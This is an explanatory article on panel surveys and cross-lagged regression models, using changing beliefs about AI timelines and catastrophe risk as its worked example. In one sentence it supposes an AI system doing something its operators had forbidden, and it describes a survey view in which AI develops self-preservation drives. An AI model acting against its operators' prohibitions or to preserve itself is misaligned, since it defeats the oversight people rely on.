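# Panel surveys and cross-lagged models of how AI risk beliefs change

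## What does following the same people show that a single survey of AI risk beliefs cannot?

Surveys of AI risk beliefs collect the opinions of AI researchers, forecasters and the public on what advanced artificial intelligence will do, and when. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) counted 19 surveys on when machines would match human abilities, the oldest from 1972. Researchers now ask about danger as well, and three beliefs come up often: when AI will reach human level (a person's "timeline"), whether people will be able to control it, and how likely it is to end in catastrophe, which usually means human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

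People who expect human-level AI soon often also doubt that anyone will control it and put a higher probability on catastrophe. Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on making AI systems do what people want, expressed all three beliefs in September 2026 when he said that he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as reported by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. We can't tell from this statement whether expecting AI sooner made him more worried, worry made him expect it sooner, or something else changed both beliefs.

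*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) illustrates how much a single survey can show. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Three of the statements correspond roughly to timing, control and catastrophe. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

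| Average agreement, 1 to 5 | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Safety researchers rejected all three statements much more firmly than the other two groups, but there were at most about ten of them. The answers went together less closely in the other two groups, where industry respondents were slightly less inclined than academics to call AGI distant but slightly more inclined to call the risks overstated. Across individuals, Field found two clusters of correlated answers. People with the "AI as controllable tool" view expect AI to have no goals of its own and think people can switch it off. People with the "AI as uncontrollable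 agent" view expect AI to develop drives for self-preservation and want researchers to take catastrophe seriously.

Field's evidence on timing is weaker than it looks. The separate question on timelines was about when people *should* build AGI, so it measured a preference rather than a forecast. The statement in the table comes closer to a forecast, but it also includes a judgement about priorities (AGI is far away, so it is not worth worrying about).

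### Why the beliefs might go together

One possible explanation is a shared disposition, a lasting trait or outlook that shapes several beliefs at once. Someone who distrusts technology companies, or who readily pictures machines as agents with purposes, might lean towards both early dates and bad outcomes without connecting the two. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Lasting differences in outlook would produce such disagreement, but these people may also differ in what they have read or whom they trust. The observation is also only a general remark, in a text that language models drafted under human direction.

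People may instead reason from one belief to another (belief-to-belief inference). The most familiar argument is that if human-level AI arrives soon, researchers will have less time to learn how to control it, so catastrophe is more likely. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks down the arguments of speakers on AI risk, records two speakers who also reasoned from timing. They argued that if the risk is centuries off, action now will hardly affect it, and later generations will be better placed to act. Strictly, their argument makes the risk less urgent but not less likely, and a loosely worded survey question will not separate the two.

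Beliefs about risk can also change beliefs about timing. A person who comes to think AI is dangerous may start following the field closely, notice how fast it moves, and expect advanced AI sooner. Or they may expect governments to step in, and so expect it later. These two responses predict opposite correlations between perceived risk and expected arrival date.

News can also change two beliefs at once. If an AI system does something impressive that its operators had forbidden, someone who reads about it could conclude that advanced AI is closer than they thought and also harder to control. The two beliefs would change together even though neither had influenced the other. Statisticians call such news a time-varying confounder because it changes between survey rounds and affects both beliefs.

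All of these accounts predict the clusters in Field's data. For example, respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar sub-goals, such as staying switched on) tended to disagree that catastrophic risks are overstated, though the correlation was modest (−0.23). Field suggests that scepticism may come partly from unfamiliarity with the safety literature. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and a person's outlook or circle of friends could lead them both to read the literature and to worry.

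Field did try to change people's opinions within the survey. Respondents rated the statements, read one of four randomly assigned passages, and rated the statements again. Worry rose slightly, but not enough for Field to conclude that the reading had any effect. Field takes this as support for the idea that the two worldviews are robust. They may be, but a passage that takes less than five minutes to read is a weak intervention, and only 87 of the 111 respondents continued past it into the last third of the survey. Field lists as a limitation that the study did not assess how stable changes of opinion are over long periods.

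### Asking again

A cross-sectional survey questions a group of people once. Researchers can repeat it in two ways, and what they can learn depends on which they choose.

In a repeated cross-section, researchers put the same questions to a fresh sample each time. The best-known example in this field is the survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a project that studies the effects of human-level AI. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reused almost all of the questions from 2016 and 2022, and a further round followed in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, reports the series. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061 in the 2016 round, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in 2024. Between the last two rounds, the median probability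 they gave to extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%.

So forecast dates moved earlier while worry rose, as we would expect if researchers inferred danger from timing, but the series doesn't track how individuals changed their minds. The researchers whose dates moved earlier may not be the ones whose risk estimates rose. Part of any change in the averages may also come from a change in who is surveyed. AI Impacts surveys researchers who recently published in leading conferences and journals, and Portfolio notes that the companies building the most advanced systems publish less and less there.

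A panel survey asks the same people the same questions more than once, and each round is called a wave. *Description, prediction and causation*, a review of methods in research on child development, describes the usual panel as having many people and few waves (say, fewer than eight). The ongoing Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI experts this way.

Averages from new samples can stay flat while individuals change their forecasts a lot. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed a new sample of conference authors and also returned to people who had answered a 2016 survey. The new sample's forecast for the year with a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2060, close to the 2058 from the 2016 survey. Among the 49 returning respondents whose answers they could match, the year moved from 2062 to 2076. That shift was not statistically significant in so small a group. The questions also differed, since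 the new sample forecast machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical paid worker, while the returning respondents kept the stricter 2016 wording of "every task".

The main drawback of a panel is attrition, the loss of respondents from one wave to later ones. Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people surveyed in 2016; 84 replied, and 49 remained after exclusions and matching. Attrition makes estimates less precise, and it also distorts them if people with particular views are more likely to drop out. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia made up 29% of those who did not reply and 14% of those who did, and in the new 2019 sample such people gave timelines 49% shorter than people with North American degrees. The panel may therefore have lost a disproportionate number of people who gave early dates. This is uncertain, because when Zhang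 and colleagues considered all the demographic variables together, none of them significantly predicted who replied.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience at a Harvard event where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Before the event 129 people answered and afterwards 113 did, but only 89 answered both times, so there was attrition even over one evening. Among those 89, the average probability of catastrophe rose by 6 percentage points. Two separate samples could have shown an average rise, but not how many people changed their answers. Because Kestin and Soares could match individuals, they could report that 61% did not change their answer, 33% moved up and 7% moved down. Some real movement probably went unrecorded, since the answer options were ranges up to 20 points wide. People who had heard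 little about the subject moved up by 12 points on average, while none of the ten self-described experts moved up and two moved down. The organisers did not ask about timelines, so their data cannot show whether people who changed their estimate of the risk also changed their timelines.

### Differences between people and changes within them

When the same person has answered several times, analysts can split each answer into the person's usual level and a departure from it. *Association between prior-night sleep and next-day fatigue in older adults*, a diary study, gives the example of a person who averages 8 hours a night in bed but spends 2 hours less or 1 hour more on particular nights. Comparing the 8-hour average with other people's averages gives a between-person difference, and the 2 hours less is a within-person change.

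The same split works for beliefs. In each of the three waves of the invented panel below, Ada, Ben and Cleo give the year by which they expect human-level AI and the probability they assign to an AI catastrophe.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2030, 62% | 2032, 56% | 2034, 62% | 2032, 60% |
| Ben | 2046, 27% | 2043, 30% | 2046, 33% | 2045, 30% |
| Cleo | 2060, 6% | 2063, 12% | 2057, 12% | 2060, 10% |

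Every column shows the familiar pattern. Ada expects AI first and worries most, and Cleo expects it last and worries least. The correlation between year and probability across the three people is −0.96 or stronger at every wave.

Reading along the rows gives a different picture. Ada's date moves two years later and her probability falls by 6 points, then her date moves another two years later and her probability returns to where it started. Ben's date moves three years earlier and then back, while his probability rises by 3 points each time. Cleo's date moves three years later as her probability doubles, then six years earlier while her probability stays the same. Once each person's average is subtracted from their answers, the correlation between date and probability is exactly zero for all three. An analyst with one wave might have concluded that persuading Cleo of an earlier date would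 make her more worried, but her own answers don't support that.

*Age Trajectories of Perceptual Speed and Loneliness*, a study of ageing, makes the same point about health. If one person is lonely and has poor cognitive functioning while another is neither lonely nor impaired, this does not show that either person's cognitive functioning would decline if they became lonely.

Now keep every date as it was and change only the probabilities:

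| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2030, 64% | 2032, 60% | 2034, 56% | 2032, 60% |
| Ben | 2046, 28% | 2043, 34% | 2046, 28% | 2045, 30% |
| Cleo | 2060, 10% | 2063, 4% | 2057, 16% | 2060, 10% |

The averages have not changed, and the correlation down each column is still about −0.98 or −0.99. But now, for all three people, a date one year later than usual goes with a probability 2 points lower than usual, so the within-person correlation is −1. Someone who saw only wave 1 would have 62%, 27% and 6% in one case and 64%, 28% and 10% in the other, and could not tell that the two sets of people change their minds so differently.

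A shared disposition fits the first table well but cannot by itself explain the second, because a constant trait cannot make Ben's answers change at wave 2 and change back at wave 3. The first table does not rule out inference, though. Ada may have concluded from short timelines that AI was dangerous, but done so ten years before the panel began and held both beliefs steadily since. The panel would miss that inference because it records only changes that happen while it runs. She may also be slow to draw conclusions, so that a change in her date affects her probability only a wave later.

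The second table is what we would see if people quickly inferred one belief from the other, but it does not show which belief came first. News could also have produced this pattern if it reached only some people or if they interpreted it differently. A report that pushed everyone the same way could not have produced it alone, because at wave 2 Ada's and Cleo's dates move later while Ben's moves closer.

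In real panels, differences between people do not always match changes within the same person over time. *Why partisans feel hated* (Lees, Cikara and Druckman, 2024) used a panel of Americans surveyed before and after the 2020 presidential election to study how much people overestimate the other party's dislike of their own. People who posted more about politics online were no more or less accurate than people who posted less, so a single survey would have suggested that posting was irrelevant. But people who began to post more became more accurate.

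Lees and colleagues are cautious about what this establishes. A within-person comparison controls for a person's stable characteristics, such as personality, but it does not rule out the influence of other things that changed over the same weeks. It also can't show which answer changed first when both come from the same wave. To study order, an analyst has to check whether a change in the date a person gives at one wave predicts the probability of catastrophe they give at the next, and whether the reverse holds. Cross-lagged panel models make both comparisons at once, though only some versions, such as the one with random intercepts, first separate out each person's usual level.

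## How does the ordinary cross-lagged model work, and where does it go wrong?

The ordinary cross-lagged panel model (CLPM) skips that separation. It predicts each belief at one wave from both beliefs at the wave before. Let X stand for how soon a person expects human-level AI (a higher score means sooner) and Y for how likely they think catastrophe is. Both are distances from the panel's average at that wave. The model is then a pair of regression equations:

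Xₜ = αXₜ₋₁ + βYₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Yₜ = δYₜ₋₁ + γXₜ₋₁ + vₜ

The autoregressive effects, α and δ, measure how strongly a belief at one wave predicts the same belief at the next. If δ is 0.8, someone whose estimated probability of catastrophe was 10 points above average will tend to be 8 points above average a wave later, provided their timeline was average.

The cross-lagged effects are β and γ. To estimate γ, the analyst in effect compares people who gave the same probability of catastrophe at the first wave and checks whether those who expected AI sooner gave a higher probability at the second. To estimate β, the analyst makes the same comparison with the two beliefs swapped. Analysts usually standardise both effects, so a γ of 0.25 means that a difference of one standard deviation in timelines goes with a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation in the probability of catastrophe a wave later.

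The residuals u and v are the parts of the current answers that the earlier answers don't predict. The model lets them correlate within a wave. News that reached only some respondents and changed both beliefs would produce such a correlation.

The CLPM tracks how people move relative to one another. Every score is a distance from that wave's average, so a shift that affects everyone equally doesn't change the estimates. If everyone in the panel moved their dates five years earlier, for example, none of the four coefficients would change.

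### Why researchers compare the two cross-lagged effects

A cause comes before its effect. If people's beliefs about AI timelines drive their fear of catastrophe, timeline beliefs measured early should predict later fear better than early fear predicts later timeline beliefs. *A Cross-Lagged Panel Analysis of Psychometric Intelligence and Achievement* applies this reasoning to school results, where nobody can run an experiment to settle whether intelligence raises achievement or the reverse.

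Researchers originally compared plain correlations across waves. Rogosa criticised the practice in 1980, and *Testing Mediators of Youth Intervention Outcomes Using Single‐Case Experimental Designs* cites his warning that it can give spurious results about which variable is the cause. One problem is that some answers are steadier than others. A blog post, Replication Index's *Why Most Cross-Lagged Models Are False*, gives an example from four yearly surveys of Berkeley students. Depression correlated at −0.44 with self-esteem a year later, while self-esteem correlated at only −0.36 with depression a year later. Self-esteem was also much steadier (one year's answers correlated at about 0.76 with the next year's, against 0.43 for depression), which can make depression look like the stronger influence even if it isn't. If two things are correlated today and one of them barely changes, today's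 value of the other will still correlate with it next year.

The CLPM deals with this by controlling for the earlier value of the belief it predicts. Researchers then compare β with γ, much as they used to compare the correlations. *A Multi-Site Study of Traumatic Brain Injury in Mexico and Colombia* found that healthy family dynamics predicted later coping (0.22), while coping hardly predicted later family dynamics (0.06, not significant). It concluded that family dynamics had more "causal preponderance" over that interval. A researcher on AI risk beliefs who found a large γ and a small β would be tempted to conclude that people infer danger from short timelines.

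### How a steady outlook produces a false effect

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed why this conclusion may be wrong. The CLPM connects a person to their own past only through their previous answer. This implies that someone far from the average will drift back towards it wave after wave, and the model has no term for a person who is always more worried than others. A tutorial on their paper, *A better cross-lagged panel model, from Hamaker et al. (2015)* (2017), quotes their description of this assumption, that there are "no trait-like individual differences that endure".

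Suppose instead that nobody in a panel ever changes their mind. Each person has a fixed outlook on timing and a fixed outlook on catastrophe, and neither affects the other. Across people, each outlook has a variance of 1, and the two correlate at 0.8. Each answer is the person's outlook plus fresh random noise with a variance of 0.5, because people round differently or feel gloomy that day.

Each answer then has a variance of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Two answers on the same belief at different waves share only the outlook, so they correlate at 1/1.5 = 0.667. Answers on different beliefs correlate at 0.8/1.5 = 0.533, whether they come from the same wave or different ones. The standard formula for a regression with two predictors gives the cross-lagged effect:

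γ = (0.533 − 0.667 × 0.533) / (1 − 0.533²) = 0.178 / 0.716 ≈ 0.25

The second belief has the same variances, so β is also 0.25. The autoregressive effects are both 0.53, and the residuals u and v correlate at 0.16. Neither belief affected the other, and nothing else moved both at once, but an analyst would conclude from these estimates that short timelines make people worry, that worry shortens their timelines, and that something else, perhaps news, moves both beliefs at once.

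Two respondents, Dan and Eve, illustrate where the 0.25 comes from. Both score 1 on catastrophe at the first wave, somewhat above average, but Eve also scores 1 on timelines, while Dan scores −1. The model predicts that at the next wave Eve will score 0.78 on catastrophe and Dan 0.29, and on average such predictions will be right. Dan's late timeline suggests that he isn't a worrier by temperament, so his high catastrophe score was probably a blip, and his next answer will fall back. Eve's high score fits her other answer and is more likely to be her usual level. Timeline answers thus carry information about the outlook behind a noisy catastrophe score, and in the regression that information appears as an effect of timelines on catastrophe.

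This is regression to the mean. *Inconclusive evidence for causal effects between rumination and sleep problems* uses it to challenge a study of 373 Chinese students that interpreted cross-lagged effects between brooding and bad sleep as causal. *The Spurious Prospective Associations Model (SPAM)* makes the argument with a model in which a single general trait, such as negativity, influences both measures. That is very close to the idea that a shared disposition produces both short timelines and fear of catastrophe.

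The size of the false effect depends on the noise and on how closely the outlooks go together:

| Correlation between outlooks | Noise variance, timelines | Noise variance, catastrophe | False effect of timelines on catastrophe | False effect of catastrophe on timelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 (one outlook behind both) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
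| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hamaker and colleagues warned that the CLPM can mislead researchers about whether an effect exists, which effect is stronger, and whether it is positive or negative. The first row of the table shows the first error, and the fourth row shows the second. In the fourth row, people answer the catastrophe question less consistently than the timeline question, which makes timelines appear three times as influential as catastrophe estimates even though timelines have no influence. This seems a realistic worry for AI surveys, since many respondents have probably thought more about when AI will arrive than about whether to write 3% or 10% for extinction.

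The CLPM can also get the sign of an effect wrong. Growing worry could make people expect governments to step in, so that when someone's fear rises above its usual level, their expected date moves later at the next wave. If the true effect is −0.2 and everything else in the first row is unchanged, the CLPM estimates the effect of catastrophe on timelines at about +0.16, because the lasting link between the two outlooks outweighs the small change within each person.

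With enough waves, the mistake can show up in the data. In the invented panel, answers about catastrophe at waves 1 and 4 correlate at 0.67, because the outlook never changes. The fitted CLPM implies a correlation of 0.37, because in the model the correlation shrinks with each step between waves. Replication Index found the same kind of failure in the Berkeley data, where depression in the first and fourth years correlated at 0.403 and the CLPM implied 0.157. Two waves can't reveal the mistake this way, because the model fits any set of two-wave correlations perfectly. Usami, Todo and Murayama reviewed more than 300 medical papers with cross-lagged models for a 2018 preprint, and 49% had only two time points.

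### How often false effects turn up

Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, ran simulations and concluded that under realistic assumptions the CLPM is "very likely" to find cross-lagged effects that do not exist, and can sometimes underestimate ones that do. False effects are more likely to be statistically significant in larger samples. For the panel in the first row of the table, a rough estimate from the usual standard error formula is that the false effect of timelines on catastrophe would be significant about half of the time with 50 respondents, about four times in five with 100, and nearly always with 200. Zhang and colleagues followed 49 matched respondents from 2016 to 2019, and a panel of that size would have about an even chance of showing the false effect.

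Those rates depend on numbers I invented for the example, so evidence from real surveys matters more. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects*, a preprint, fitted the CLPM to randomly chosen pairs of variables from a large longitudinal study, keeping only pairs that correlated between 0.20 and 0.70. At least one cross-lagged effect was significant in 98% of pairs, and the median effect was larger than the median in published research. Some of these pairs may be causally connected, so 98% is not strictly a false positive rate. Still, when nearly every pair produces a significant effect, finding one between timelines and fear of catastrophe isn't much evidence that either affects the other.

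### The defence: lasting differences are often the point

Some researchers want to keep the CLPM. *Testing Prospective Effects in Longitudinal Research* (Orth, Clark and colleagues, 2021) compared it with six newer models, using data on self-esteem and depression from 10 samples of 326 to 8,259 people. Only the CLPM and the random-intercept version (RI-CLPM) could be estimated properly in every sample. The RI-CLPM fitted the data better, but the CLPM's cross-lagged effects were more consistent across samples.

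Orth and colleagues' main argument is about what researchers want to know. In a passage that Replication Index quotes, they give the example of a psychologist who wants to know whether children of warm parents develop higher self-esteem than children of colder parents. The RI-CLPM instead tests whether a child who gets more warmth than usual at one point has higher self-esteem than usual afterwards, which is a different question and may be of little interest. They therefore recommend the CLPM for questions about differences between people and the RI-CLPM for questions about change within them, and they want researchers to choose between the two based on theory, regardless of which fits better.

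I think the consistency of the CLPM's estimates is weak support for them, because steady traits and noisy answers bias the estimates and are found nearly everywhere. Repeating the invented panel with a large sample would give an estimate near 0.25 every time. A scornful Replication Index post argues similarly that the apparent effect of self-esteem on depression is an artefact. In its analysis of the Berkeley data, the effect disappeared when the model allowed for influences specific to each survey occasion. A small effect (−0.08) remained in a second sample, surveyed every two months, so the post does not show that self-esteem never matters.

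The argument about theory is better, and it applies to AI risk beliefs. If someone made an inference long before the first wave, as Ada may have done, it now appears as a lasting difference between her and other people, so the RI-CLPM will miss the inference.

But the CLPM can't detect it either. Suppose the correlation of 0.8 in the invented panel arose entirely because people long ago inferred their views on catastrophe from their timelines. The correlations among the survey answers would be the same as before, so the CLPM would again give 0.25 in each direction, including an effect of catastrophe views on timelines that never existed. The estimates would also be the same if distrust of technology companies had produced the 0.8 instead.

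The 0.25 is still useful for prediction. Among people who now give the same probability of catastrophe, those who expect AI sooner tend to give higher probabilities next time. Orth and colleagues go further, and describe a CLPM effect as one in which people low in self-esteem relative to others go on to "experience a subsequent rank-order increase in depression". But nobody in the invented panel became more worried in any lasting sense, because their answers only varied around stable outlooks.

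The CLPM has no place for a shared disposition, although by the logic of the defence it should suit one, since a shared disposition is an explanation based on lasting differences between people. *A better cross-lagged panel model, from Hamaker et al. (2015)* demonstrates in code that fitting the CLPM is the same as fitting the RI-CLPM with the variation in people's stable levels, and the covariance between those levels, fixed at zero. An analyst who fits the CLPM therefore rules out a shared disposition before looking at the data, and any association it created has to show up elsewhere, partly as cross-lagged effects.

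Fixing those terms at zero would be harmless if people had no stable levels, and *To Vary or Not To Vary* (2025) notes that the RI-CLPM may overfit the data in that case. But then today's AI optimists and pessimists would probably become indistinguishable over enough waves, which seems implausible. The RI-CLPM estimates the stable levels instead of assuming there are none. *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* argues that it isn't always needed, because researchers can sometimes measure the confounding traits and adjust for them directly.

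## How does the random-intercept model separate a stable outlook from one belief moving another?

The random-intercept cross-lagged panel model (RI-CLPM) estimates each person's usual level on each belief. Only departures from those usual levels enter the regressions, so someone who is always worried and always expects AI soon adds nothing to the cross-lagged effects. Hamaker and colleagues proposed the model in their paper criticising the CLPM.

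### The equations

Take one person's answers at wave t, with X for timelines and Y for catastrophe as before, except that X and Y are now the answers themselves and not distances from the panel's average. The model splits each answer into three parts:

Xₜ = μₜ + κ + pₜ

Yₜ = πₜ + ω + qₜ

- μₜ and πₜ are the panel's average answers at wave t. They absorb anything that moves everyone equally.
- κ and ω are the person's random intercepts, which measure how far their usual level on each belief lies above or below the panel's average. They have no t because they stay the same for the whole panel.
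- pₜ and qₜ are the person's departures at that wave, which is whatever remains.

The lagged regressions connect only the departures:

pₜ = αpₜ₋₁ + βqₜ₋₁ + uₜ

qₜ = δqₜ₋₁ + γpₜ₋₁ + vₜ

The letters are the same as in the CLPM, but here they describe departures from each person's own usual level. If δ is 0.5, someone who is 10 points more worried than usual will on average still be 5 points more worried than usual at the next wave, provided their timeline was at its usual level. If γ is 0.3, someone whose timeline score is one point above its usual level will on average have a catastrophe score 0.3 points above its usual level at the next wave, provided their catastrophe score was at its usual level. β is the corresponding coefficient from catastrophe to timeline, and u and v are the parts of the new departures that the old ones don't predict.

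A person's departure can change even when their answer doesn't. Suppose the panel's average probability of catastrophe rises from 10% to 15% after some alarming news, and that Fay, whose usual level is 8 points above average, answers 20% both times. Her first answer is 10 + 8 + 2 and her second is 15 + 8 − 3, so her departure fell 5 points, from +2 to −3, because the average rose and her answer didn't.

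In a real panel, nobody knows that Fay's usual level is 8 points above average, and three answers are too few to estimate it precisely. The analyst doesn't need that number, because the model instead estimates how much the intercepts vary across people and how strongly they are related, using the variance of κ, the variance of ω and their covariance.

In *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, Usami (2022) recommends reporting the share of each variable's variance that comes from the intercepts. In a study of Tokyo teenagers, that share at age 10 was about 25% for depressive symptoms, 55% for sleep duration and 75% for body mass index. The same measure for people's estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe would show how much of their disagreement is stable.

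The model also assumes that the gaps between people's usual levels stay constant. If committed worriers grew a little more worried every year while sceptics didn't change, the widening gap would appear in the model as a series of departures from those usual levels. Another assumption is that the intercepts don't correlate with the departures. Usami notes that analysts with at least four waves can drop this assumption, but the variance then no longer divides cleanly into a stable part and a changing part.

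### Why the model needs three waves

The data for a model of this kind are the variances and covariances of the answers. With two beliefs and three waves there are six answers per person, which gives 6 variances and 15 covariances, or 21 numbers. The RI-CLPM has 20 parameters to estimate from them:

- 3 for the variances and covariance of the intercepts
- 3 for the variances and covariance of the departures at wave 1
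- 6 for the variances and covariances of the residuals at waves 2 and 3
- 8 for the lagged effects, four from wave 1 to wave 2 and four from wave 2 to wave 3

The model's wave averages don't affect the count, because each one corresponds to its own observed average. Two waves provide only 10 variances and covariances for estimating 13 parameters, so many different sets of values fit equally well.

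| Waves | Variances and covariances | RI-CLPM parameters | CLPM parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| 3 | 21 | 20 | 17 |
| 4 | 36 | 27 | 24 |

In the invented population where nobody's outlook changed, the CLPM still gave cross-lagged effects of 0.25. With only two waves of data, two explanations would fit perfectly. In the first, people have stable outlooks that correlate at 0.8, and neither belief affects the other. In the second, people have no stable outlooks, and each belief affects the other by 0.25. The third wave distinguishes them, because the second explanation implies that answers on the same belief at waves 1 and 3 correlate at only 0.49, while in the data they still correlate at 0.67.

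Having enough variances and covariances doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Cao (2026), in *The Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model as a Statistical Model*, proves that two waves are never enough and works out exactly when three are. If the lagged effects are the same between every pair of neighbouring waves, three waves are enough unless some departure from people's usual levels, or some combination of departures in the two beliefs, carries over in full from each wave to the next. Such a departure never fades, so the model can't distinguish it from a difference in usual levels.

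Someone who reads a convincing argument about AI risk may change their mind permanently. If most changes in a panel were nearly permanent, the random-intercept model might still have a unique solution in theory, but the data would provide little evidence of which differences between people were long-standing and which were recent.

### Two populations, one with an effect and one without

The first population is the one with fixed outlooks (variance 1, correlation 0.8) and fresh noise (variance 0.5). In a second, hypothetical population, timelines do affect beliefs about catastrophe. The outlooks are the same, and the departures from them again have a variance of 0.5. But half of each departure carries over to the next wave (α = δ = 0.5), and a person whose timeline is shorter than usual becomes more worried a wave later (γ = 0.3). Catastrophe beliefs have no effect on timelines (β = 0), and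 the residuals u and v are independent.

This table shows how answers at each wave covary with answers at wave 1. In the wave 1 column, the entry for a belief paired with itself is its variance.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No effect** | | | |
| Timelines, with timelines at wave 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Catastrophe, with catastrophe at wave 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Catastrophe, with timelines at wave 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
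| Timelines, with catastrophe at wave 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Timelines affect catastrophe** | | | |
| Timelines, with timelines at wave 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.125 |
| Catastrophe, with catastrophe at wave 1 | 1.5 | 1.28 | 1.155 |
| Catastrophe, with timelines at wave 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.975 |
| Timelines, with catastrophe at wave 1 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.825 |

In the population with no effect, each belief's covariance with its wave 1 value falls by 0.5 between waves 1 and 2 and then stays the same. That 0.5 must come from departures from people's stable levels, and since these departures don't carry over to wave 2, all four lagged effects are zero. The remainder is stable, so the intercepts have variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, which makes their correlation 0.8. The RI-CLPM's estimates therefore match the true values, without the false effects.

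In the other population, the covariances are still declining at wave 3. The covariance of wave 1 timelines with catastrophe beliefs rises from 0.9 at wave 1 to 1.0 at wave 2, while the covariance of wave 1 catastrophe beliefs with timelines falls from 0.9 to 0.85. This asymmetry comes from γ.

To get the actual values, Cao subtracts neighbouring waves. The intercepts contribute the same amount at every wave, so they cancel, and what remains depends only on the departures. The change in each covariance from wave 2 to wave 3 is then the change from wave 1 to wave 2 passed through the lagged effects. For catastrophe beliefs this gives two equations, one for covariances with timelines at wave 1 and one for covariances with catastrophe beliefs at wave 1:

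−0.025 = 0.10δ − 0.25γ

−0.125 = −0.22δ − 0.05γ

The only solution is δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3. The same steps for timelines give α = 0.5 and β = 0, and the intercepts again correlate at 0.8.

| | No effect: RI-CLPM | No effect: CLPM | Timelines affect catastrophe: RI-CLPM | Timelines affect catastrophe: CLPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines on later catastrophe (γ) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Catastrophe on later timelines (β) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.10 |
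| Timelines on later timelines (α) | 0 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Catastrophe on later catastrophe (δ) | 0 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Correlation between intercepts | 0.8 | none | 0.8 | none |

An analyst who used the CLPM would estimate nearly the same effect of timelines on catastrophe in both populations, 0.25 where the true effect is zero and 0.24 where it is 0.30. Other estimates would differ, but the analyst couldn't tell from the results which effect was real.

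The CLPM can also understate an effect. Cao gives a formula for the gap between the two models. If everything else in the second population stayed the same, the CLPM would overstate a true effect smaller than about 0.19 and understate a larger one.

The cross-lagged panel model (CLPM) can also hide an effect completely. Cao works through a case in which the lasting levels of the two variables correlate at −0.5 and half of each departure from a person's usual level carries over to the next wave. A panel on AI beliefs could look like this if the people who expect AI soonest were mostly enthusiasts who expect it to go well. If shorter timelines raised worry by 0.125, the CLPM would estimate the effect as zero. If they raised worry by less than that, the estimate would be negative, as though shorter timelines reduced worry.

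### What each explanation predicts

The RI-CLPM gives three kinds of results that bear on why AI risk beliefs go together. The explanations predict different patterns in them:

| Explanation | Correlation between intercepts | Cross-lagged effects | Same-wave correlation of departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared disposition shapes both beliefs | Positive | Zero | Zero |
| People inferred one belief from the other before the panel began | Positive | Zero | Zero |
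| Shorter timelines make people more worried, about a wave later | None needed | γ positive, β zero | Weakly positive |
| Shorter timelines make people more worried within days | None needed | β zero, γ uncertain | Positive |
| Worry makes people follow the field and expect AI sooner | None needed | β positive, γ zero | Weakly positive |
| Worry makes people expect governments to slow AI down | None needed | β negative, γ zero | Weakly negative |
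| The same news moves both beliefs | None needed | Zero, or falsely positive both ways | Positive |

These explanations can all be partly true. In the second invented population, people have strongly correlated outlooks and also infer danger from short timelines, and the model detects both. So a panel would probably not favor a single explanation, but it could show how much of the association is stable and how much arises as people change their minds.

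A large correlation between intercepts would not prove that a shared disposition exists, because an old inference like Ada's raises the correlation just as much. A disposition might also affect more than a person's usual level of each belief. If distrustful people shift both beliefs more strongly after every alarming headline, their disposition will also make their departures from those levels correlate.

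Departures in the two beliefs can also correlate within a wave when nothing moves both at once. In the second population they correlate at 0.2, because someone whose timeline shortens at one wave becomes more worried at the next, when half of the change in their timeline remains. An analyst looking for the effects of news or quick inference should therefore use the correlation between the residuals, u and v, which is zero in this population.

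If people draw the inference within days, a survey every six months will record both changes at the same wave. The cross-lagged effect, γ, then depends on which belief returns to its usual level faster. If worry rises with the change in timelines and both fade at the same rate, γ is zero. It is positive if changes in worry unrelated to timelines fade faster than changes in timelines, and negative if they fade more slowly.

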